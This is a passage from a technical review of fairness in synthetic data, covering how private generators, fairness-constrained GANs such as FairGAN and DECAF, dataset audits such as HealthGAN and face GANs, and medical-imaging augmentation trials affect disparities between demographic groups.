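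The MST results show that a generator can nearly match each group's outcome rate without reproducing the parity gap. MST's synthetic data had nearly the right share of high earners among both men and women, but the classifier's parity gap was less than half the gap from real data because the classifier predicted too few high incomes for both sexes.

### Why the verdicts depend on the method

*Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models* (Ganev, Xu and De Cristofaro, 2023) reports that graphical models and GANs use their privacy budgets differently. Graphical models use theirs to measure columns. If they measure the number of women and men, noise that changes each count by a few people hardly affects either group's share of a large dataset. Errors are more likely in combinations of columns that the model did not measure or that contain few people. GANs use some of the budget at each training step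 and never count the groups directly, so a rare group's share depends on how much its few records influence the noisy training.

The studies also differ in what they measure. PrivBayes narrows the difference in group sizes in the 2022 experiments and the difference in outcomes in the 2024 ones. Both changes depart from the source data, but a study that measures only equality between groups will count them as improvements, while one that measures accuracy for the smaller group may count them as harmful. The GANs may also have performed poorly partly because the Adult and COMPAS training sets have fewer than 50,000 records, and GANs tend to need more.

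### Newer deep generators

Diffusion models have since improved on private GANs overall. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, a September 2026 comparison of ten generators, reports average distances across pairs of Adult columns of 0.22 for a private diffusion model, 0.31 for DP-CTGAN and 0.90 for DP-GAN. Without privacy noise, the diffusion model's distance was 0.10. The paper does not break these distances down by group, and an average can be low even when one group's distance is high. In the census experiment, the average of AIM's distances weighted by group size would be about 2.6, although the distance for Black people was 8.

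Breakdowns by group are still uncommon. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that only two of seven representative papers on generating tables evaluated fairness.

*Memisis* (2026) tested GANs, autoencoders, a diffusion model and another deep generator on records of psychiatric diagnoses and compared the results across groups. The diffusion model came closest to reproducing the original false positive rates by race. However, each generator learned from only 1,000 real rows and produced 500 synthetic ones, and the data included too few Asian and Hispanic patients for reliable estimates.

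For images, the usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that a neural network extracts from real and generated pictures. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much FID varied between demographic groups when Stable Diffusion generated medical images. The standard deviation was about 29 points for skin images, 4 for brain scans and 3 for chest X-rays. The paper's modified model, which resamples rare combinations of group and disease and rewards features that physicians look for, reduced these to about 18, 1.4 and 2.

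Sample size complicates such comparisons because FID is higher when there are few images, even if their quality is the same. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when comparing three chest X-ray generators in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. Their model, which encodes age, sex and race separately from the clinical text, had the lowest distance in all 16 combinations of these attributes with at least 20 images. They could not tell the generators apart in combinations with fewer images. Correcting for sample size rarely changed which generator did best within a group, but raw FID differences between large and small groups may still partly reflect their sizes.

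None of these experiments separates approximation error from estimation error. Andrey and colleagues expect that both occur in deep generators but are harder to tell apart there, because these models have no explicit list of links for researchers to inspect.

### The assumption that the source data is sound

Tests of how accurately a generator reproduces real data use that data as the standard, even where it is biased. In the psychiatric records, false positives are more common for Black men than for white men, and the diffusion model preserved this disparity because it reproduced the records closely.

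A developer who distrusts the source data could correct it first and then require an accurate copy. Pereira and colleagues tried this with a version of COMPAS in which some labels had been changed to remove discrimination. A classifier trained on the corrected records had a parity gap of 0.025 between Black and white defendants, compared with 0.205 for the original records. Training on AIM's copy of the corrected data produced a gap of 0.009, but training on MST's copy produced a gap of 0.185, almost as large as before the correction. This may be because MST dropped the direct link between race and reoffending, which the correction had weakened, and kept the strong links that connect the two through prior crimes.

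## Tests of generators designed to remove disparities

Some generators are designed to depart from the source data by removing a chosen link between group and outcome. Closing the gap in the loan table requires changing at least 60 of its 1,000 records, for example by turning 60 refusals in group B into approvals.

Most of these generators produce data to replace the source data, not to supplement it. If the lender added 1,000 synthetic applicants with equal approval rates and the same group sizes to its 1,000 real ones, the statistical parity difference would only halve, to −0.15.

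### An adversary that guesses the group

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, added a second adversary to a GAN. The generator receives a group and some random noise, and produces the rest of the record, including the outcome. One network tries to tell real records from synthetic ones. Another sees a synthetic record without its group and tries to guess the group. The generator learns to make both fail by minimising

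V₁ + λ × V₂

where V₁ and V₂ measure how well the two networks do, and λ sets the weight on fairness.

Requiring features and outcomes together to have the same distribution in both groups is stricter than requiring equal outcome rates. When the real groups differ, no generator can fully meet this requirement and also match the real data, so the output is a compromise.

In the Adult census records, the gap between men and women in high-income rates was 0.199. In synthetic data generated by FairGAN, it was 0.041. A linear support vector machine trained on the synthetic data had a gap of 0.046 in its predictions for real people, compared with 0.178 after training on real data. Its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.2%. These are averages over five synthetic datasets, and the 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.042, so a single dataset could do much better or worse.

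### Cutting causal links

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which columns influence which. Its GAN has a separate network for each column, which takes as input only the columns with arrows pointing to that column. The generator fills in each record column by column, in the order of the arrows.

To cut an arrow after training, the researchers give the network a substitute value. The network for loan approval might receive a randomly drawn group instead of the applicant's own. They offer three definitions of fairness, each with its own cuts:

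- **Unawareness** removes the direct influence of the group on the outcome.
- **Conditional fairness** also removes indirect influence, except through columns that someone has judged legitimate.
- **Demographic parity** cuts the outcome's links to every column associated with the group.

For example, someone might find it acceptable for education to affect a person's job prospects through their résumé, but not for race to affect a person's chance of a loan through their postcode.

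The table shows results for Adult, averaged over ten runs. The parity gap is the absolute statistical parity difference in a neural network's predictions for real people. The column before it shows how much the predictions change when only the person's sex is switched.

| Training data | AUC | Effect of switching sex | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
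| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The unawareness result looks too good, since the cut leaves all the indirect influence in place. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024) repeated the test in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, using a logistic regression and code from a replication study. DECAF without cuts widened the parity gap from 0.187 to 0.347, and the unawareness version still had a gap of 0.294. The demographic parity version reduced it to 0.011, with an AUC of 0.687.

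The choice of substitute value also affects the outcome. Suppose group were the only influence on approval in the loan table. Drawing the group at random would give everyone a 44% chance of approval, while treating everyone as a member of group A would give them a 50% chance. Both close the gap, but the random draw spreads the unfair refusals across both groups instead of removing them. van Breugel and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed value when they know which group suffered discrimination.

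They also added a bias to 379 credit applications by changing some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals, then tested classifiers on the original labels. For the affected group, AUC was 0.713 with no links cut and 0.877 with the direct link cut. Removing a bias can improve accuracy if the test labels are free of it.

### A fairness penalty in training

Abroshan and colleagues look for the distribution closest to the real one that also meets a fairness constraint. Two extra networks predict the synthetic outcome from the columns judged legitimate, and only one of them also sees the group. If the group adds no information, both predict equally well. The generator therefore minimises

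usual GAN loss + λ × |L₁ − L₂|

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' prediction errors. If no columns count as legitimate, the penalty pushes towards equal outcome rates.

On Adult, with λ at 0.005, a logistic regression trained on the synthetic data had a parity gap of 0.022 on real people and an AUC of 0.833. Training on real data gave a gap of 0.187 and an AUC of 0.885. Data from FairGAN and from DECAF's demographic parity version gave similarly small gaps in this test but lower AUCs, 0.774 and 0.687 respectively.

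However, switching only a person's sex changed the predictions by 0.153, compared with 0.065 after training on real data. The classifier apparently closed the gap partly by treating otherwise identical women and men differently. A lender may be prohibited from doing that, and if it drops the sex column, the gap may return. A heavier penalty did not always narrow the parity gap. With λ at 0.1, the gap was 0.261, wider than with real data.

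The researchers also tried counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The generator produces each synthetic student's grade twice, with the same random input but a different race, and training penalizes any difference between the two grades. On records of 21,790 US law students, this method's error in predicting first-year grades was 5% to 9% higher than that of a model that used every column. Its predictions for white students and their simulated Black counterparts were closer together than those from a model that ignored race, though the counterparts come from an assumed causal model.

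### Why fair data can produce an unfair model

*TabFairGAN*, by Rajabi and Garibay (2021), learns to copy the real data, then trains further with a penalty on the gap in outcomes between groups. In *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022) found that TabFairGAN's data could have nearly equal outcome rates while a classifier trained on them still had a wide gap on real people. This happened at most penalty strengths, except weak ones, which left the data unfair too, and very strong ones, which made the generator produce only the most common outcome.

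The loan table shows how this can happen. Suppose the loan officers approved every homeowner and nobody else, so half of group A and a fifth of group B own homes. A generator could close the gap in approval rates by shuffling the group labels, which would give both groups a rate of 44%. But a classifier trained on the shuffled data would still learn to approve homeowners, so it would approve 50% of real applicants in group A and 20% in group B.

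As a baseline for FairGAN, Xu and colleagues generated synthetic Adult records and assigned sex at random, which left a gap of 0.0025 between the sexes in the data. A linear support vector machine trained on these records had a gap of 0.002 when tested on synthetic records but 0.158 on real ones, not far below the 0.178 it had when trained on real data.

Changing outcomes instead of group labels may not work either. Suppose the generator changes 48 renters in group B from refused to approved and 48 homeowners in group A from approved to refused. Both groups again have a 44% approval rate, but 89% of homeowners and only 9% of renters are labeled approved. A classifier that picks the more likely outcome still approves every homeowner and no renters, even if its inputs include each applicant's group.

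FairGAN's stricter condition has the same weakness. If 44% of synthetic applicants in each group own homes, and the generator approves all of them, nobody can guess an applicant's group from the record, but a classifier trained on these records still approves homeowners. FairGAN's small gap on real people therefore probably depends on how its generator changed the relationship between features and income, a change the condition does not guarantee.

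Van Breugel and colleagues call synthetic data fair only if the best classifier trained on them is fair on the real population. For demographic parity, they cut the outcome's links to columns that are associated with the group in the real data. In the example, they would cut the link between homeownership and approval. If the data contained nothing else, every applicant would have a 44% chance of approval, so the classifier would refuse them all. It would need other columns, unrelated to group, to make useful decisions.

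A generator can also weaken such a link without removing it. In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021), a parity penalty raised the disparate impact ratio in the data from 0.33 to 0.88. A proxy for sex remained correlated with sex but became much less correlated with income, so it would be less useful to a classifier predicting income.

Abroshan and colleagues offer a mathematical reply. If a classifier has an error rate e on the synthetic data, its gap on synthetic people is at most

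g + e × (1/a + 1/b)

where g is the gap in the data and a and b are the groups' shares. If the synthetic data are also close to the real data, the gap on real people cannot be much larger.

These bounds are too loose to help the lender, so a developer has to measure the gap on real people. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, an error rate of 5% allows a gap of 0.31 even when the data have no gap. Extending the bound to real people adds about 119 times the total variation distance between the real and synthetic data. Removing the original gap requires a distance of at least 0.06, which puts the bound above 1, the largest possible gap.

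### Newer generators

*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* applied DECAF's cuts to ten generators and measured the results on records of real people. The generators included diffusion models and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. The table shows the average parity gap on Adult, with AUC in brackets. The private generators ran at ε = 10.

| Generator family | No cuts | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
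|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical models | 0.210 (0.794) | 0.125 (0.737) | 0.103 (0.640) |
| GANs | 0.164 (0.770) | 0.036 (0.612) | 0.018 (0.535) |
| Diffusion models | 0.159 (0.805) | 0.039 (0.622) | 0.025 (0.493) |
| TabPFN | 0.200 (0.846) | 0.081 (0.655) | 0.056 (0.489) |

The newer generators produced more useful data before the cuts but lost most of that advantage afterward. Under demographic parity, classifiers trained on data from the diffusion models and TabPFN ranked people no better than chance. Cutting only the direct link preserved AUC but reduced the gap by at most 0.02.

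The researchers then checked how much of the improvement came from worse prediction. On 11 datasets, they randomly scrambled labels until a classifier's AUC fell by as much as it had with the cuts. With TabPFN, this noise narrowed the gap 98% as much as the demographic parity cuts did, and 82% as much as the conditional cuts. For diffusion models, the figures were 96% and 75%. The conditional cuts therefore reduced the gap somewhat more than random noise did, but the demographic parity cuts hardly improved on it.

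The comparison did not include language models. Recasens and colleagues tested prompt instructions with a similar aim, and these narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others.

Newer GANs have not solved the problem either. *FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) penalises gaps in the predictions that a classifier trained on real data makes for synthetic people. When the researchers targeted race in Adult, the parity version turned a gap of 0.10 in the data into one of 0.65 in the opposite direction. They also report a gap of zero between women and men for a neural network trained on TabFairGAN's data, but the network's balanced accuracy was 0.5, which it could have reached by giving everyone the same prediction. They appear to have cross-validated the classifiers on generated data, a kind of test that the shuffled records in the FairGAN study passed easily.

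A simpler design may work better than deep generators. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) reports that its method, which uses decision trees, balances fairness and usefulness better than they do. The method can produce 10,000 records with ten columns in about a second on an ordinary processor.

### The choice of definition and causal graph

The choice of fairness definition can matter more than the choice of generator. In the Adult experiment, DECAF's demographic parity version cut the links to income from sex, marital status, relationship, occupation, working hours, type of employer and education. The conditional version kept the last four links, which raised AUC from 0.672 to 0.769. Whether occupation is a legitimate influence depends on why women and men hold different jobs, which cannot be determined from the census data. Similarly, *Portable Causal Fairness* treats prior offences as a legitimate influence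 in two of its three COMPAS set-ups, although a criminal record may partly reflect where police make arrests.

DECAF's users also have to supply a causal graph. The 2026 researchers drew theirs by hand. Van Breugel and colleagues used graphs that algorithms had inferred from data. To test the effect of mistakes, they randomly deleted, added and reversed arrows in the credit graph. Deletions lowered the quality of the synthetic data, but the other changes did little harm. However, they added only arrows that created no new path from ethnicity to approval, so the additions did not test the mistakes most relevant to fairness. DECAF also cannot enforce equal opportunity, because that depends on the classifier's errors as well as on the data.

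When an organisation publishes the synthetic data, it makes these choices for every user. That protects people from developers who would ignore fairness, but a developer who prefers a different definition of it cannot restore the links that the publisher removed.

### Comparison with reweighting

Simpler methods often do as well. *Portable Causal Fairness* compared the methods on data from MST, a private graphical model, using XGBoost as the classifier. On Adult at ε = 10, demographic parity cuts left a gap of 0.006, compared with 0.085 for reweighting and 0.073 for no correction. On COMPAS, reweighting left a smaller gap than the cuts (0.093 compared with 0.148), but the cuts did better at ε = 1. Adjusting the classifier's predictions to equalise error rates left gaps of 0.015 on Adult and 0.023 on COMPAS at ε = 10. None of these classifiers was much more accurate than always predicting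 the most common outcome, so the comparison cannot show which method preserves useful predictions.

Two other comparisons favour simpler methods. Abroshan and colleagues found that models trained with FairBatch, which changes how often training uses real records from each group, were more accurate than models trained on their synthetic data at similar parity gaps. In tests by Panagiotou and colleagues, models trained on data from ordinary generators, with label rates matched across groups, had smaller gaps and higher AUCs than models trained on TabFairGAN data.

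A lender training a model on its own records therefore has little reason to prefer a fair generator. An organisation has more reason to use one if it cannot release its real records and cannot control how others will train on the synthetic data.

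## Audits of finished synthetic datasets against their sources

An auditor with access to the source data can compare it with the synthetic dataset group by group and look for groups that have grown, shrunk or disappeared. This works for published datasets and for any kind of generator. It also doesn't require retraining the generator to see what would change, which people who receive a synthetic dataset usually cannot do. But the comparison cannot by itself identify the cause of a difference, because the auditor does not control how the generator was built or trained.

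### HealthGAN and the log disparity measure

In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2021), Bhanot, Qi and colleagues audited three datasets generated with HealthGAN in earlier studies. The first imitates records of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. The second imitates a US survey of when more than 30,000 people slept, and the third imitates insurance claims for over 280,000 children, some of them autistic.

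Their main measure is the log disparity, which compares a group's odds in the two datasets:

log disparity = ln (odds in synthetic data / odds in real data)

A group's odds are its share of the dataset divided by everyone else's share. The real sleep survey has 13,135 men and 17,391 women, so the odds for men are 0.7553. The synthetic version has 12,806 men and 17,194 women, so the odds for men are 0.7448. The ratio of synthetic to real odds is 0.986 and its logarithm is −0.014, so men's share fell only slightly. The logarithm for women is +0.014.

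Bhanot and colleagues adapted their thresholds from the 80% rule. They call a group adequately represented if its log disparity is within 0.105 of zero (an odds ratio between about 0.9 and 1.11). A group is highly under-represented below −0.223 (a ratio of 0.8) and highly over-represented above +0.223. Groups missing from the synthetic data have no finite score, so they get a separate category.

The measure would flag the copy of the loan table that lost half of group B's approved applicants. Those applicants have a log disparity of −0.71, compared with −0.16 for group B's refused applicants and +0.08 for each group A cell.

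To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, because testing dozens of subgroups will produce some false alarms. For men in the sleep survey, z is −0.85, well short of the usual cut-off of −1.96. The test can easily miss losses in small groups. If a group shrinks from 10 records in 1,000 to 5, its log disparity is −0.70 but z is only −1.3.

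The intensive-care data had the clearest problems. Black patients and patients who died within 30 days were highly under-represented, while white and Asian patients were highly over-represented. The excess of white patients was concentrated among men aged 81 or older. The dataset's makers had designed it to reproduce a study of race and 30-day mortality, so the errors affected the columns its users would need.

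In the synthetic sleep survey data, every age group and both sexes had about the right share, but there were too few women aged 75 or older and too many men aged 25 to 34. A correct share doesn't guarantee realistic records, so the researchers also compared each group's average sleep over time in the real and synthetic data. The correlation was weakest for people aged 75 or older. That may partly reflect the measure, since older people's sleep hardly varied from day to day, and small errors can greatly weaken the correlation between two nearly flat lines. A measure that only counts how often both lines move in the same direction gave different results for some groups.

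In the insurance claims, the correlations were much lower for Asian children than for others in five of the seven types of condition, including seizures and sleep disorders. Chance may explain some of that difference if the claims cover few Asian children.

### Three generators trained on the same hospital records

An audit of one generator cannot separate the generator's faults from difficulties in the source data. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three GANs on MIMIC-III and grouped the patients by survival, race, age band and sex. About 71% of the patients were white, 8% Black and 2% Asian.

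The three generators made different errors:

- CTGAN produced too few white patients who survived, especially older women, and far too many Black men who died.
- MedGAN produced far too few Asian patients over 65 who died, and far too many Black women who died in two of the four age bands.
- HealthGAN produced far too few Black patients who died, in every age band and for both sexes. (Elsewhere, the paper describes its share of Black men who died as fairly proportionate.)

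One generator inflated a group that another nearly lost, a difference that must come partly from the generators' designs or from chance differences between training runs. Small groups are harder to learn, but that does not explain why the two generators erred in opposite directions.

Salarian and colleagues also use the name "log disparity", but they compare shares instead of odds. The two versions nearly agree for small groups and can differ widely for large ones. Suppose white patients rise from 71% of the real data to 76% of the synthetic data. The odds version is +0.26, which counts as highly over-represented, while the share version is +0.07, which counts as adequate.

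The researchers then tested a remedy. They generated extra records for every combination of sex, race and age with fewer than 150 real patients, enough to bring each up to 150. One filter removed records that looked unlike the real data, and another rejected batches of records that a classifier could easily distinguish from real ones. They added the remaining records to the real data, trained the generator again, and compared its new output with the original patients. The table shows how many combinations of survival, race, age and sex fell into three of the five categories.

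| Generator | Highly under-represented, before | After | Adequate, before | After | Highly over-represented, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25 | 12 | 31 | 44 | 17 | 14 |
| HealthGAN | 24 | 13 | 25 | 47 | 26 | 15 |
| CTGAN | 21 | 16 | 22 | 31 | 32 | 26 |

The paper also gives a second figure, 38, for HealthGAN's adequate groups after augmentation.

All three generators improved, but the added records may not be the only reason. With HealthGAN, the excess of surviving white women aged 66 to 80 shrank, although white women of that age were far too numerous to receive extra records. Retraining alone might have produced some of the changes, and the researchers did not report repeated runs without augmentation.

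The remedy also works only if the generator keeps under-representing small groups. Augmentation doubles a group of 75 real patients, so a generator that copied the augmented data exactly would over-represent that group by a factor of about two. The remedy would therefore score worse against the original data as the generator improved.

### Missing countries and implausible combinations

A synthetic dataset can lose whole categories as well as part of a group. Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, describe experiments at two Swedish universities with US census records of adults, which they date to 1990. The people in the source came from 40 countries. One of the first synthetic versions contained only 31, because the other nine had very few people in the source. Rare occupations and education levels disappeared too.

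TabFairGAN was one of the generators that tended to drop rare cases, and its fairness penalty does not protect people whose country of origin is rare. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to mode collapse and to software settings that cut off extreme values, but they do not report a test that separates the two causes. They kept the rare cases by adjusting the generators, but only because they already knew which cases to look for.

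A generator may preserve every category but combine them wrongly. The source had one person recorded as both female and a husband, while a synthetic copy had 259. The copy also had 333 people who were both single and a husband or wife, including more than 100 never-married husbands who earned less than $50,000. Widowed women who worked in tech support appeared in the source but not in the copy. Lee and colleagues call such errors "intersectional hallucinations". The same copy reproduced the relationship between age, income and sex fairly well.

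Checking one column at a time cannot detect records whose values contradict each other. Suppose 40% of the people in a table are husbands and a third are women. A generator that filled in the two columns independently would get both percentages right, yet about 13% of its records would be female husbands.

A simple rule could delete the single husbands, but Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can remove these errors completely, because synthetic data must differ from the source to be useful. This overstates the problem, since a new record can differ from every real one and still be plausible. They also object, more practically, that there are too many combinations to check. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs of columns, 455 sets of three and 1,365 sets of four, each with many possible values. An auditor therefore has to choose which combinations matter for the intended use. This copy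 might be suitable for a study of age, income and sex, but not for one of widows in technical jobs.

A combination of attributes that appears in the synthetic data but not in the source is not always an error. A small sample of real people lacks many combinations that exist in the population, and developers often use augmentation to fill such gaps. Deciding whether a new combination is plausible takes knowledge from outside the data.

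### Faces of engineering professors

Photographs don't come with labels for sex or race, so auditors need someone to add them. In *Imagining an Engineer*, Jain, Manikonda and colleagues (2018) collected 13,634 face photographs of engineering and AI researchers and trained DCGAN, an early image GAN, on them. Fifteen people judged each image in a sample of real faces and a sample of generated ones. The share of faces that a majority of raters considered mostly feminine fell from 16.7% in the real sample to 5.1% in the generated one, and the share they considered non-white fell from 30.9% to 13.6%. Each sample had only about 60 images, so the first drop was from ten faces to three.

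Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study, *Imperfect ImaGANation*, using 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at highly ranked US universities. They trained each image generator three times and took 50 images from each run. Feminine faces fell from 20% of the real sample to 6.7% of DCGAN's output, and non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.3%. ProGAN, a newer design meant to produce more varied images, roughly preserved the share of feminine faces but reduced non-white faces to 11.3%.

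Non-white faces made up 24% of the real sample, but with only 50 photographs, their share of the full dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. DCGAN produced almost no non-white faces, well below that range, but ProGAN's smaller loss is less certain.

The labels add more uncertainty. In the 2018 study, raters agreed much less about skin colour than about gender, with kappa scores of 0.33 and 0.77 (a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement). In the 2020 study, raters agreed less about DCGAN's feminine and non-white faces than about its masculine and white ones, which suggests the minority faces were of poorer quality. Some may not have received a majority of raters' votes because they were blurred.

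Jain and colleagues therefore also ran Microsoft's face classifier on 5,000 images from each source. It labelled 16.5% of the real professors as female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's faces and 14.8% of ProGAN's. The human ratings also showed a decline, but for DCGAN they put the fall in the share of women at two thirds, while the classifier put it at less than a third. The classifier labelled 3.9% of faces from AdaGAN, another design intended to prevent mode collapse, as female, but the images were so poor that it could not assign a sex to 11.8% of them.

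Adding as many DCGAN faces as there were real ones would lower the share of feminine faces in the dataset from 20% to about 13%, according to the human ratings. The researchers also trained CycleGAN, which alters existing pictures, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. In the examples they show, it lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine, but they did not count how often this happened.

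### Newer image generators

More recent generators can stay much closer to their source. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models and a GAN called BigGAN on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. The generators received no labels or text prompts. A classifier then labelled 10,000 generated images and a held-out set of real ones, so any consistent errors it made would affect both.

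For the large diffusion model, the average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for attributes with a fairly clear divide, such as "male" or "eyeglasses", and at least 3.25 points for attributes that vary by degree, such as "young" or "smiling". Part of the larger shift comes from forcing a continuous quality into two categories. Many faces lie close to the classifier's line between young and not young, so a slight change in the images can move a large number of them across it.

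BigGAN and a smaller diffusion model both had larger shifts than the large diffusion model, even though BigGAN and the large model had similar scores for image quality. Image quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a generator has preserved the mix of people.

The contrast with the professor study may be due to better generators or to CelebA having more than ten times as many images. CelebA has no race labels, so Zhang and colleagues could not test for the severe loss of non-white faces seen with DCGAN.

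Tools that edit photographs allow a more direct comparison, because each output has its own source image. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent editing tools on 84 portraits, balanced by race, sex and age, with 20 instructions for each portrait, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned race or skin colour. Two AI models compared the pictures and rated skin as lighter in 72% to 75% of edits of Black and Indian people, 54% of edits of East Asian people and 44% of edits of white people.

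Human raters checked a sample and also found differences by race, but they saw less lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change, they gave average scores of about 3.2, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 from the AI models. Describing the person's features in the instruction reduced unwanted changes of race, most of all for Black people, but the researchers analysed this remedy for only one editor, FLUX.2-dev.

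A developer who edited photographs of Black people to get more training examples could therefore end up with lighter-skinned faces still labeled "Black". Seo and colleagues compared the edits with the input photographs, not with the editing models' training data, so their results do not show whether the models exaggerate a skew in that data.

### Effects on models trained on the data

None of these audits trained a downstream model, so they cannot show whether the errors would make its predictions worse for anyone. Evidence from health records suggests that the overall effect can be small. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) reports simulations with 12 large datasets in which hallucinated records were often very common but had little or no effect on models that predict patients' outcomes.

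Synthetic data can produce good predictions overall and still contain errors that matter to particular groups. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* (2026) describes synthetic records that contained too many women. The generator also had trouble reproducing neuropsychiatric conditions in men and rare cancers in women. A hospital that wanted to predict those cancers would have reason to avoid the dataset, even if it works well for diabetes patients as a whole.

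## Trials of added synthetic data in medicine and face recognition

Several research teams have trained models with and without added synthetic data and compared the results for real people in each demographic group. Most of these trials use medical data, because hospitals often have few scans of patients from some groups.

### Chest scans for COVID-19

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in slices of chest CT scans. They compared ten groups of patients, defined by sex and five age bands. To generate synthetic slices, they took Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image model, and trained it further on 62,829 real slices. It produced 40,000 synthetic slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis.

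They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN count the false positives and false negatives. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose a group has 90 slices with COVID-19 and 10 without. A classifier that correctly identifies 88 of the 90 but only 2 of the 10 is right 90% of the time, but its MCC is 0.27.

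| Training data | Mean MCC of the ten groups | MCC of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Class-balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| All real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

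A model trained on synthetic slices and 40,000 real ones had an MCC of 0.31 for the worst group, compared with 0.17 for a model trained only on real data, with 18,499 more real slices. When the mixture included only 500 real slices, the model did worse than the one trained on the full real dataset. The researchers conclude that the synthetic slices did harm, but they did not train a model on the 500 real slices alone, so the lower score may simply reflect the loss of more than 99% of the real data.

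Training on the synthetic slices and then fine-tuning on 585 real ones gave the best result for the worst-performing group. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold reduction in real data. However, the generator had been trained on 62,829 real slices from 644 other patients, so the whole procedure used more real scans than the baseline.

The test data also overlap with the generator's training data, because all the real test sets come from a pool of 933 patients that includes those 644. The synthetic slices may therefore carry information about the test patients that the baseline model never had. The worst group's score may depend on very few people, since some groups have fewer than 200 slices in the smaller test set.

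The overlap cannot explain every result. When the synthetic slices copied the original mix of patients instead of a balanced one, models trained on them first scored about 0.12 lower and did not beat the baseline with any amount of real data. Both sets of slices came from the same generator, so balancing the groups probably helped.

### Synthetic images as a marker

Mixing real and synthetic images can fail because a model may learn to tell them apart by the slight artefacts that generators leave. If only some groups have synthetic images, the model may use those artefacts to predict the label.

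Suppose a dataset has 1,000 real photographs of women, of whom 50 are smiling, and a developer adds 900 synthetic photographs of smiling women. Half the women in the dataset now smile. But a model that labels a woman as smiling if it detects artefacts, and as not smiling otherwise, labels 1,850 of the 1,900 photographs correctly. It would label every woman in new, real photographs as not smiling.

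*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that adding synthetic images cannot remove this problem if they can be told apart from real ones, because the real images remain as skewed as before. Giving every group the same number of synthetic images weakens the clue but does not remove it. The theorem does not show that a model will use the clue, since that depends on how easy the artefacts are to detect.

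Their remedy is to train the model in two stages, first on a balanced set of synthetic images and then on the real ones. Because neither stage mixes the two kinds, recognising artefacts does not help the model predict the label. Ibrahim and colleagues later used the same order for CT scans.

Qraitem and colleagues tested the remedy on faces and animals. In the animal dataset, for example, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The table shows the lowest accuracy for any combination of animal and background, averaged over several degrees of skew.

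| Training on the animal images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% |
| Real mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% |
| Real mixed with synthetic images that fill the gaps | 59.5% |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6% |

On celebrity photographs in which smiling was linked to sex, the two-stage method raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 82.3%. Worst-group accuracy still reached 69.6% when the synthetic images had the same skew as the real ones, so almost half of the improvement did not require balanced images.

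The second stage can reintroduce the original bias because the real images are still skewed. Resampling the real images or giving more weight to the worst-performing group added about three points to worst-group accuracy on average. Similar methods also helped when the researchers mixed real and synthetic images and treated the real and synthetic members of each group as separate groups. They raised one mixture's average worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% that the two-stage method achieved without them.

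### Chest X-rays

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to add examples of under-represented conditions and groups to medical training sets. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier study assessed fairness on X-rays for sex and race separately, using one fairness measure and one outside dataset.

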